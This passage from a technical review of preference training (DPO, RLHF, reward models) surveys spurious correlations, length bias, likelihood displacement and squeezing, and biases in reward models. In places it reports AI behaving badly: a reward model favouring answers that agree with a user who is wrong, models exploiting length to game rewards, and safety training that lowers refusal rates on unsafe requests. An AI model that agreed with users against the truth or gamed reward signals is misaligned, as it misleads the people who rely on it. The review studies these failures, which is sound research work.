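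A small experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues shows that a slight change in the data can trigger starvation. They trained a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When a small shift opened a gap of 0.1 between them, it learned a nearly straight boundary through the gap that used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, dropout, batch normalization, the Adam optimizer and a different architecture all failed to restore the curve. Replacing weight decay with a penalty on large outputs did restore it, because the penalty discourages the network from becoming ever more confident based on one feature.

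Starvation can also be useful. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that if the dominant feature stays reliable after training, ignoring the weaker ones keeps the network from overfitting to noise. A developer therefore has to know which features will stay reliable before calling starvation a fault.

A related tendency of neural networks, called simplicity bias, is to rely on the simplest features that predict the labels. It concerns which features a network learns first, and gradient starvation is one reason the network may then learn no others.

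### A theory for preference pairs

Those results concern classifiers, which label one example at a time. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory for pairs of answers. It uses the simplified model introduced earlier, a log-linear policy that gives each feature of an answer a weight. It calls features causal if they determine how good an answer is, and spurious otherwise.

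The first DPO step changes each feature's weight in proportion to how much more of that feature the chosen answers have than the rejected ones, on average. A spurious feature therefore gains weight at the first step if chosen answers have more of it on average.

To find where training ends, Moya and colleagues assume that margins stay small enough to treat the sigmoid as a straight line. (The error is below 0.02 for margins up to 1.) The weights, measured from those of the reference model, then settle at

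θ* = (2/β) Σ⁻¹ μ.

With one causal feature c and one spurious feature s, the spurious weight works out as

θ*_s = (2/β) · (Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_cs μ_c) / (Σ_cc Σ_ss − Σ_cs²).

The first term in the numerator is mean spurious bias, such as chosen answers being longer on average. The second is correlation leakage, in which the spurious feature gains weight because its differences correlate with differences in a causal feature. Leakage can occur without mean bias, and its direction can be unexpected. Because of the minus sign, a positive correlation on its own gives the spurious feature a negative weight.

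Moya and colleagues state in theorem 4.1 that if either the mean bias or the correlation is present, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning it is zero only when the terms happen to cancel. Both μ and Σ depend on the data's source, not on the sample size. They therefore conclude that collecting more pairs from the same source does not remove the reliance on the spurious feature.

A second result, Theorem 5.3, splits the trained model's shortfall after deployment into two parts. Estimation error comes from the finite sample and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs. Shift error comes from relying on features that no longer correlate with quality, and it stays the same when more pairs are added. If the spurious features keep the relation to quality they had in training, relying on them does no harm.

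### Whether more data really fails to help

A standard result in statistics appears to contradict theorem 4.1. When labels follow the logistic formula, logistic regression recovers the true weights as the data grows, so a feature that doesn't influence the labels gets a weight of zero. For a log-linear policy, DPO is logistic regression on feature differences. If a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and ignores length, DPO should therefore give length a weight of zero, given enough data and training.

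The formula for θ* gives the same answer. Suppose the judge's choices follow Bradley-Terry with true weights θ†, which are zero for every spurious feature. When margins are small, the average difference between chosen and rejected answers is

μ = (β/2) Σ θ†.

Substituting this gives θ* = θ†, so the spurious weight is zero. Mean bias and leakage may both be large, but they cancel exactly.

The two terms in the numerator also cancel in the worked example, where μ_c = 0.2, μ_s = 0.8, Σ_cc = 0.04 and Σ_cs = 0.16, giving 0.04 × 0.8 − 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.

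The two results make different assumptions about the labels. Theorem 4.1 allows any values of μ and Σ, and for arbitrary values exact cancellation is unlikely. When the labels come from a Bradley-Terry judge who uses only causal features, μ and Σ are related in exactly the way that produces cancellation. Moya and colleagues do assume that spurious features don't affect human preferences, but they never use this assumption in their proof, and they note that the theory doesn't require a Bradley-Terry judge.

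Their practical conclusion may still be right, because a language model can rarely read the causal features exactly. Suppose that half the variance in the model's reading of quality is noise, and that length has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. The best linear prediction of quality then puts a weight of 0.43 on the reading and 0.29 on length. With a perfect reading, the weight on length would be zero. Training on more pairs would not change these weights, because length carries information that the noisy reading lacks. On this account, a conspicuous feature keeps its weight as long as the model has trouble detecting what that feature stands in for.

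Short training produces similar reliance even when the limit is zero. In one simulation, Moya and colleagues generated labels from five causal features alone and correlated five spurious features with them. They trained on 10,000 pairs for 15,000 steps, with 30 random seeds. The weight on the spurious features rose above its predicted value and then drifted down, much as b does in the worked example, but was still too high when training ended.

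In another of their simulations, one causal feature and the spurious feature changed together in every pair, so no amount of training on that data could have taught the model to distinguish them. That experiment used reward learning as in RLHF. For a linear model, the loss is the DPO loss with β set to 1 and a reference of zero, so the theory also applies to reward models.

### Experiments on reliance and its consequences

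Moya and colleagues also tested a neural network whose inputs were the causal and spurious features scrambled together by a fixed random network. After training, it ranked pairs correctly about 70 percentage points more often when the spurious features agreed with true quality than when they opposed it. When they opposed it, accuracy was only about 25%, well below chance, and stayed roughly level as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000.

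This is good evidence that more data can fail to help, but the design made that outcome almost certain. The causal features were much noisier than the strongest spurious feature, so the spurious feature tracked quality better in the training data. The result supports the noisy-reading explanation more than it supports theorem 4.1.

In an experiment closer to practice, Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO to choose between two hotels described in ordinary prose. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees were irrelevant, but in the training data they correlated with quality at a strength of 0.99.

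| Relation of the irrelevant details to quality | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92% |
| None | 74% |
| Reversed | 64% |

When the details are unrelated to quality, accuracy drops to 74% because they add noise to every comparison, even though they don't systematically mislead the model. When the relation is reversed, the model still chooses correctly more than half the time, so it must have learned something about price and location as well. Adding randomly labeled pairs of near-equal hotels, so that they made up 30% of the training pairs, raised accuracy in the reversed case to 87%.

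The hotel results show reliance after one epoch on 5,000 pairs (about 625 steps), but not whether it would have faded later. Because the correlation was so strong, the training set contained few clear exceptions, and the worked example suggests that this would make recovery slow. Moya and colleagues did not vary the number of ordinary pairs in this experiment, so their claim about data size is based on the simulations and the small network.

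### Mixed results on larger models

A broader set of experiments found much weaker effects. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal et al., 2025) compared SFT, DPO and KTO on training data with artificial patterns planted in either 10% or 90% of the examples. KTO learns from answers marked good or bad individually instead of in pairs. The experiments used nine datasets and three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and produced 162 trained models.

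Some patterns added unnecessary text to the chosen answers, such as a date or the word "number". Others narrowed the data, for example so that every correct answer to a maths problem fell between 1 and 5. The table shows accuracy on the underlying task, averaged over the three models, as the share of data with the pattern rises from 10% to 90%.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
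| Maths: certain words in chosen answers | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: answers limited to 1–5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents: certain words in chosen answers | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Documents: a date in chosen answers | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents: answers found late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
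| Documents: chosen answer always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: chosen answers use three set words | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

The two remaining instruction tasks were so hard that no method averaged more than about 13% on either.

DPO never lost more than three percentage points. SFT had most of the large losses, including a 36-point drop when nearly all its training examples were refusals. Shuieh and colleagues describe preference methods as more vulnerable on document questions. Those methods were less accurate than SFT there at both 10% and 90%, which supports the description better than their change in accuracy between the two levels does.

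This seems to be evidence against the worry that a conspicuous feature keeps a model from learning the real one. Dates and stock words are very conspicuous, and at 90% they should dominate the first steps of DPO. But there are two reasons for caution.

The DPO models may not have changed much. Shuieh and colleagues trained them for one epoch with large batches of 512 and a learning rate of 0.000003, while SFT ran for three epochs at nearly seven times that rate. The paper does not report the models' scores before training, so stable accuracy could mean either that DPO is robust to the pattern or that it taught the models very little.

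Second, task accuracy measures reliance only indirectly, because a model can learn to put a needless date in every answer and still answer correctly. The hotel experiment set the spurious features against quality and checked which the model followed. These tests used a wider range of ordinary questions, where the planted pattern seldom conflicts with the right answer, so a model could rely on it heavily without losing any accuracy.

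### Length as the standard case

Length is the obvious feature that researchers have studied most in real preference data. It also affects the DPO margin directly, which a hotel's street number does not. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments the model writes one at a time, so the implicit reward is also a sum over tokens.

Suppose training has made a writing style slightly more likely, with an average log-ratio of +0.02 per token. A 300-token answer in that style has a total log-ratio of 6, and a 100-token answer has 2. With β at 0.1, the longer answer's implicit reward is 0.4 higher, although its tokens have gained no more on average. If the average log-ratio per token is negative, as it can be under likelihood displacement, the shorter answer has the higher implicit reward.

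In 2023, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues reported that rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over SFT models. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* found in 2024 that DPO, which has no separate reward model, also exploits length. Shuieh and colleagues cite both as cases of over-optimization, in which a model may learn only to write longer responses.

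More recent measurements suggest that how strongly DPO pushes a model towards length depends a great deal on the dataset. The three-word gap in HH-RLHF is a small mean bias, so the first DPO step should do little to favour length there. In UltraFeedback, by contrast, the vitamin D scores rose with each longer and fuller reply. A length bias found with one set of pairs is therefore weak evidence about another.

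It is also hard to say how much of the preference for length is spurious, because longer answers often contain more information, which readers may want. Moya and colleagues give an example of two hotel descriptions, one that praises the service and location and another that adds a detailed list of amenities. They regard the two as equally good and the list as mere verbosity. But a traveller who needs parking would probably prefer the description with the list, and Moya and colleagues count amenities towards quality in their own hotel experiment.

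## Why some pairs are barely learned or learned backwards

A model can fail to learn a preference even when no conspicuous feature competes with it. The reference model may favour the rejected answer so strongly that training greatly reduces the loss without making the model favour the preferred one. The two answers may also be so similar that lowering the probability of the rejected answer lowers that of the preferred answer too. Researchers described both problems in 2024, and later work has confirmed that they are common and revised parts of the explanation.

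### Pairs the reference model ranks wrongly

Since a falling DPO loss does not guarantee that the chosen answer has overtaken the rejected one, Chen and colleagues worked out how low the loss must go before it does. Let c be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer minus its log-probability for the chosen one, so c is positive when the reference model has the pair in the wrong order. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only once its loss is at most

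−log σ(βc).

The two answers become equally likely when the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by c relative to the rejected answer's. The reward margin is then βc.

The unit of c is the nat, one step on the natural-log scale. A lead of 20 nats makes the rejected answer almost 500 million times as likely, which sounds extreme. But small differences add up: a 200-token answer falls about 20 nats behind if each token is only 10% less likely. With β at 0.1, the theorem gives these thresholds:

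| Rejected answer's lead in the reference model | Margin needed | Loss needed | Weight σ(−m) at that point | Training time, relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 nats | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 20 nats | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 4 |
| 50 nats | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 75 |

The last column applies Xu and colleagues' formula for a single pair trained in isolation. A 50-nat lead is not unusual. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between chosen and rejected answers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a standard deviation of 46.7 nats on UltraFeedback pairs.

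Chen and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the growth in margin came from pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the models had begun to overfit. The hard pairs were much longer than the easy ones and tended to have more ambiguous labels.

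This helps explain why finished models such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B-IT and Zephyr-7B-DPO have ranking accuracies below 60%. (The UltraFeedback figures are harsher than the others, because there a model had to put all four answers in the right order, which guessing achieves one time in 24.)

Some wrong rankings would survive even perfect training. Chen and colleagues show that if a share α of raters prefers the chosen answer, the best solution for both RLHF and DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). If the reference model favors the rejected answer by c nats, the order therefore flips only if α exceeds σ(βc). At β = 0.1, overturning a 20-nat lead takes 88% agreement among raters, and overturning a 50-nat lead takes 99.3%. A 60–40 split can overturn a lead of only about 4 nats. Raters often disagree on subtle preferences,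 so these are the most likely to keep the reference model's ranking, and the same may be true of a model's political stances.

However, that limit explains little of the observed shortfall, most of which occurs because training stops far short of the optimum. On AlpacaFarm, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 54% of pairs correctly after adjustment for length, while the ideal solution would have ranked 98% correctly at a mid-range value of β.

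Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, trace the problem to the way DPO weights its pairs. A wrongly ranked pair loses weight as soon as it improves, even though it is still ranked wrongly, while a correctly ranked pair keeps receiving updates it doesn't need. Their method gives wrongly ranked pairs a larger target margin and correctly ranked pairs no margin, and they report better ranking accuracy and downstream performance. However, some of the wrongly ranked pairs may be mislabelled, and the method would then train hardest on those errors.

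### Why better ranking need not mean better answers

Ranking accuracy compares two fixed answers, often written by other models, while win rate depends on the answers the trained model writes itself. The two can diverge because a model can correctly rank two answers it would be very unlikely to write, even as its own writing gets worse.

Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and win rate while training Pythia-2.8B, with GPT-4 judging 500 of its answers. Both rose early in training. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. They saw the same pattern when they trained separate models with more or less influence from the reference model. They suspect that pushing the margin too far damages the general writing ability a model acquired in pretraining.

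*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) tested several newer losses that learn from ranked lists of answers, and reports that all of them brought the models' ordering closer to the target. These losses did not always raise win rates, however. A ranked-list version of DPO won 69% of comparisons with the untrained model on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, but just under 49% on the 8-billion-parameter model.

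### Whether DPO and RLHF are still equivalent

Yang and colleagues argue that wrong rankings break the equivalence between DPO and RLHF. If the chosen answer's true reward is higher by Δr, RLHF's best solution gives that answer a log-probability lead of Δr/β − c, where c is the reference model's log-probability lead for the rejected answer. When c is larger than Δr/β, the ideal RLHF model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability, because the penalty for leaving the reference model outweighs the extra reward. DPO, by contrast, always pushes the chosen answer upward. Yang and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same objective only if no pair in the dataset has c larger than Δr/β, and they find that 45.5% of pairs do.

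This appears to contradict Chen and colleagues, who give both methods the same optimum even for wrongly ranked pairs, but the two papers assume different labels. Chen and colleagues assume that the data records the true share of raters who prefer each response, so DPO's margin has a finite target. Yang and colleagues assume that each pair has one fixed label, so the margin can grow without limit. With fixed labels, DPO would also overshoot RLHF's solution on pairs that the reference model ranks correctly, so the difference between the methods seems to come more from the fixed labels than from the wrong rankings.

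The 45.5% figure also depends on the scale of the rewards. The average Δr/β in the data is 0.20, which at β = 0.1 means a reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chosen answer would then win only 50.5% of the time. With differences that small, the figure is little more than the share of pairs that the reference model ranks in the wrong order. If raters preferred the chosen answers by 95 to 5, and the gaps followed a normal distribution, the figure would be about 23%.

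Their practical warning is better supported. They made deliberately bad reference models by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the rest. Many pairs moved closer to the right order than they were under the reference model but stopped just short of it, as we would expect from the shrinking weight. Their alternative, constrained preference optimization, subtracts an extra amount from each pair's margin, which keeps the weight high for longer.

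| Share of data used to damage the reference model | DPO win rate | Constrained version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of everyday user requests. With an undamaged reference model, the advantage was much smaller, 26.6% against 25.1%. A more direct repair, which treated every wrong lead in the reference model as zero, scored only 23.9%, against 34.0% for the constrained version under the same judge. So removing the reference model's errors from the loss is not enough to produce better answers.

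### Likelihood displacement

Pairs of very similar answers cause a different kind of failure, in which the chosen answer becomes less likely as the loss falls (likelihood displacement). In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that none of the causes researchers had blamed is necessary: limited model capacity, long answers, large datasets or the SFT phase. Displacement still occurred when they ran DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers, and when they ran it on models that had skipped SFT.

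| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of chosen word | Among the words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Each figure is the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability shifts to equally good answers, as in the third row, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones, such as when training a model to say "No" makes it say "Yes".

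A small example shows how this can happen. A word's score is again the dot product of its vector with the prompt's. The vectors have two coordinates, one for negation and one for emphasis, with No at (1, 0), Never at (1.5, 1) and Yes at (−1, 0). To prefer No over Never, DPO moves the prompt's vector in the direction No − Never, which is (−0.5, −1). Never expresses negation more strongly than No, so this direction points away from negation as well as emphasis.

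Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 70% for No, 20% for Never and 10% for Yes. A move of twice that direction changes the three scores by −1, −3.5 and +1. The new probabilities are 48%, 1% and 51%. No has pulled far ahead of Never, as the loss requires, and the model's likeliest answer is now Yes. (Real training also adjusts the word vectors, which this example holds fixed.)

For full-length answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs will do this. Add up the model's internal vectors at every position of the chosen answer to get H₊, and do the same for the rejected answer to get H₋. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

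H₊·H₋ − ‖H₊‖².

A higher score means the two answers are more similar. In experiments on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, models were trained on sets of 512 pairs taken from five points along the range of scores. In the UltraFeedback results, which are reported in detail, training on low-scoring pairs made the chosen answers more likely. As the score rose, this gain consistently shrank and then became a loss. Neither the number of edits separating the two texts nor a comparison of only their final internal vectors predicted displacement.

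CHES compares the two answers in a single pair to predict whether the chosen one will gain or lose probability, whereas Im and Li's distinguishability predicts how fast the model learns a behaviour.

The raw score also reflects length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the dot products between the internal vectors of different UltraFeedback answers are positive, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to H₊·H₋. In pairs with high scores, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one. This suggests that a preference for brevity is unusually prone to displacement.

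### Training to refuse, and refusing less

Displacement is often harmless in general-purpose training, where DPO improves models. Razin and colleagues looked for a setting where it would do visible damage and found one in safety training. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and had each model write two answers to every unsafe prompt in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. They always labeled a refusal as preferred over an answer that complied. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one.

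After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

This happened because both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs, so most of the dataset taught the model to tell a better refusal from a worse one. Making the worse refusal less likely also made refusals in general less likely, so training on a subtle preference undid the obvious preference for refusing over complying. Training only on these pairs, or only on pairs of two compliant answers, lowered refusal rates.

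Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. A second dataset, with refusals and compliant answers from many different models, caused no displacement.

The experiment used small models and a dataset with an unusual number of near-duplicates. But developers who keep training an aligned model on its own answers will produce similar data, because most of those answers will already be acceptable.

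### The squeezing effect

Similarity explains which pairs go wrong. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that running DPO for too long makes even the desired answers less likely. They attribute this to a squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer shifts probability to the most likely ones.

The effect follows from the softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the results. A gradient step that lowers one answer's log-probability raises the score of every other answer in proportion to its current probability. The table shows one such step, with a step size of 1, for four possible answers.

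| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68.3% | 43.9% |
| B | 30% | 25.3% | 44.2% |
| C | 9% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D frees less than one percentage point, but A gains more than eight, mostly from B and C. Pushing down A, the most likely answer, spreads its probability among the others. The squeeze is therefore worst when the rejected answer was already unlikely, as it often is when another model wrote it. Ren and Sutherland give this as one reason why training on a model's own answers works better.

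DPO also pushes the chosen answer up. At the first word where the two answers differ, the upward and downward pushes cancel for every word other than those two. After that, the model is continuing two different texts, so the pushes no longer cancel. The downward push then acts on the rejected text alone, and its effect spreads to similar passages in other answers, including the chosen one.

Later work has confirmed the effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in small softmax models, which shows that it does not require a large network. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) tracks a DPO run in which the chosen answer's probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected answer's falls throughout. *ACPO* (2026) finds the same rise and fall in models that answer questions about images. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* points out that reinforcement learning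 and machine unlearning also lower the probability of some answers, so the effect is not confined to DPO.

Some papers treat squeezing and displacement as the same thing, but squeezing alone cannot explain the one-word experiments. In those experiments, the chosen word was usually by far the most likely one before its probability collapsed. Squeezing moves probability toward the most likely word, so it would have made the chosen word more likely.

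Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, bring the two accounts together. Let s_c and s_r be the gradients that would raise the log-probability of the chosen and the rejected answer, and let ρ be the cosine similarity between them. Under DPO, the chosen answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

‖s_c‖² − ρ‖s_c‖‖s_r‖.

The first term is the direct increase in the chosen answer's probability, and the second is the decrease caused by pushing down the rejected answer. The chosen answer loses probability when ρ‖s_r‖ exceeds ‖s_c‖. At ρ = 0.8, that happens when the rejected answer's gradient is more than 1.25 times as long as the chosen one's.

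This revises the 2024 explanation. Similarity is not enough by itself, and the rejected answer must also have the larger gradient. Long answers and unlikely ones tend to have large gradients, which would fit both the length pattern in the CHES scores and the squeezing effect.

### Losses that protect the chosen answer

The simplest protection is to add an SFT term, often called NLL for negative log-likelihood, that directly raises the chosen answer's probability. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) show that this term can easily outweigh DPO's own push on the chosen answer. With β at 0.1 and the SFT term at full weight, DPO's push starts at 0.05, compared with 1 for the SFT term, and shrinks as the margin grows. The model then drifts far from the reference model. The SFT term also raises the probability of everything in the chosen answer, including what it shares with the rejected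 answer, so it does little to help the model learn the difference between them. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on chosen answers alone barely improved ranking accuracy.

An older variant called DPOP adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer falls below its starting probability. Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the model's current probability for the rejected answer in the DPO loss with a mixture of the current and reference models' probabilities. The mixture cannot fall to zero, which limits how much suppressing the rejected answer can reduce the loss. With equal parts of each and β at 0.1, suppression can add at most 0.07 to the margin, and any further increase has to come from raising the chosen answer's probability. For a single pair, they prove that the chosen answer never drops below half its starting probability as long as the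 loss keeps falling.

They compared the four losses on Qwen2.5 models. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Loss | Chosen answer's probability | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | falls | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPOP | rises a little | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO with SFT term | rises towards 1 | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
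| Bounded-DPO | rises a little | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

All three alternatives prevented displacement, but two scored below plain DPO on one of the tests. Each result comes from a single run, and most of the differences are small.

Chen, Wu and colleagues show more generally that a loss can raise the chosen answer and lower the rejected one at the same time only if the ratio of its two pushes lies within a band from ρq to q/ρ. The ratio is the push on the chosen answer divided by the push on the rejected one, and q is ‖s_r‖/‖s_c‖. DPO's ratio is always 1. With ρ at 0.8 and q at 1.5, the band runs from 1.2 to about 1.9, so DPO's ratio is too low and both answers lose probability. If the answers are less similar, with ρ at 0.5 and the same q, the band runs from 0.75 to 3 and includes DPO's ratio. Their method, reward calibration, rescales the two pushes during training to keep the ratio near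 the middle of the band.

Calibration raised DPO's average benchmark score on Mistral-7B from 24.3 to 36.4. The uncalibrated model had scored 22.7% on ARC, a four-option science test where guessing would give about 25%, so the original run had evidently collapsed, and much of the gain came from avoiding that collapse. On Qwen2.5-7B, calibrated DPO gained half a point. Calibration made little difference on either model to losses that already worked well.

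Other recent proposals aim to weaken or contain the push on the rejected answer. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reduces the update when the rejected answer is already very unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) supports this by tracing squeezing in image-and-text models to rejected answers that are too easy. *ACPO* keeps the chosen answer's reward roughly steady, so that most of the change is in the rejected answer's reward. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty behind DPO with other measures of divergence. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimizer rather than the loss, so that updates avoid the directions in which squeezing grows fastest.

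### Whether protection helps subtle preferences

None of these experiments sorted its results by how separable the pairs were, so the evidence on subtle preferences is indirect. The mathematics scores may be the most relevant, because a right and a wrong solution can differ by a few characters. Bounded-DPO scored 2.5 points higher than DPO on the mathematics test, but each score has a standard error of more than a point, so the difference could be due to chance.

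In theory, the band narrows as ρ rises and vanishes when the two gradients point the same way. Even in the middle of the band, the chosen answer's log-probability grows in proportion to 1 − ρ, so other things being equal, it grows only a fiftieth as fast at ρ = 0.99 as at ρ = 0.5. A protective loss can stop a model from learning a subtle pair backwards, but the model will still learn the pair slowly.

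Such pairs may need a different kind of training signal. Developers can drop them or use them only for SFT, but *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests a way to keep the comparison. It assumes that a pair unsuited to a margin loss can still help identify good small changes to the model, which are those that make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. A change that makes both answers less likely fails this test no matter how much the margin grows, so the test rules out displacement on the pair itself.

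## How reward models and reinforcement learning weigh strong and weak preferences

Almost all the evidence so far comes from DPO, and Im and Li left open whether their findings carry over to RLHF. In RLHF, a weak preference can be lost because the reward model fails to learn it, or because reinforcement learning does not change the policy enough to reflect the reward model's score.

### What carries over to the reward model

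The reward model minimizes the same loss as DPO, except that the margin m is now the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. Its last layer computes each score as w·h, the dot product of a weight vector w with the model's internal vector h for the prompt and answer. (Any constant added to the score cancels in m.) A gradient step on one pair therefore adds

η · σ(−m) · (h_c − h_r)

to w. If w starts near zero, the first step over a whole dataset is η/2 times the difference between the average chosen vector and the average rejected one. That is Im and Li's first step again, with free-form answers in place of persona statements, so their priority formula carries over to the reward model's last layer.

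*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives the size of the update from a single preference pair. For the last layer it is exactly σ(−m)·‖h_c − h_r‖, where m is the margin by which the model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one, and ‖h_c − h_r‖ is the distance between the model's representations of the two answers. For the rest of the network, the paper derives an upper limit proportional to the same product. Suppose a refusal and a harmful reply lie 10 units apart, and the model already ranks them correctly with a margin of 2. Two nearly identical programs, one with a fatal bug, lie 1 unit apart, and the model ranks them wrongly with a margin of −1. The last-layer updates have sizes 1.2 and 0.73, so the layer changes more for the pair that the model already ranks correctly.

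Xie and colleagues found this effect in real reward models. Among pairs with nearly equal margins, gradients still grew with the distance between the two responses. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the responses in reasoning pairs were closest together and produced the weakest gradients. Reweighting the loss to cancel the effect of distance improved results on that category by over 5%, which suggests that ordinary training had left those pairs underfitted.

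A model may learn nothing general from a pair even when the distance within it is large. If every pair differs in its own unrelated direction, the updates mostly cancel when averaged. Im and Li's distance between averages is therefore the better guide to which preference a model learns, while Xie and colleagues' distance within pairs shows which examples dominate the update.

The reward model avoids two of DPO's problems. It has no reference model's rankings to overturn, and it generates no answers, so it cannot undergo likelihood displacement. But it must be able to represent a preference to learn it. For log-linear policies and linear rewards, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* proves that RLHF has a constant extra error when the true reward lies outside the class the reward model can represent. More data doesn't remove this error, whereas DPO can reduce its own version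 by adjusting β. The paper also finds that RLHF needs less data than DPO when the reward is simpler than the policy.

### Biases in recent reward models

Current reward models still respond to conspicuous features, though not always in the expected direction. Fein and colleagues also tested the effect of length, using school mathematics problems. Each problem had three answers: a wrong one (184 words on average), a correct one (171) and a padded correct one (477). A reward model that ignored padding would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded.

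The oldest of the five models, built on the DeBERTa language model, performed at chance when the answers had similar lengths but did well when the correct one was padded, evidently because it rewarded length. Several newer models instead ranked the correct answer lower when it was padded, so a short wrong answer could beat it. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, but this reversed the bias instead of eliminating it.

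Agreement with the user is harder to correct. Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest when the user suggested nothing. They then added a user suggestion, either right or wrong.

| Reward model | Agreement when the user is wrong | Agreement when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
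| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The ideal figures would be 0% and 100%. It is easier to tell from the text whether an answer matches the user's suggestion than whether it is correct, so an obvious feature seems to be outweighing a subtle one. The two Skywork-Qwen models, which differ in size but share a training pipeline, fit the noisy-reading explanation given earlier, since the larger model should detect correctness more reliably and is less influenced by agreement. However, this is only one comparison, and AllenAI's 8-billion-parameter model does worse than the smaller Skywork-Qwen model when the user is wrong.

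The audit also found that all five reward models favoured some positions in a list of answers, with deviations of 2% to 28%. Their scores correlated with how typical an answer was of particular language models. The correlation averaged only about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative.

The audit covers only finished reward models, so its measurements don't show the order in which a model learned its preferences. Most of the tests also use questions with checkable answers, so results for honesty or tact in open conversation could be better or worse.

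### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

In the second stage the language model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the gradient for a prompt x is

∇V = E[(r(x, y) − V) · ∇log π(y|x)],

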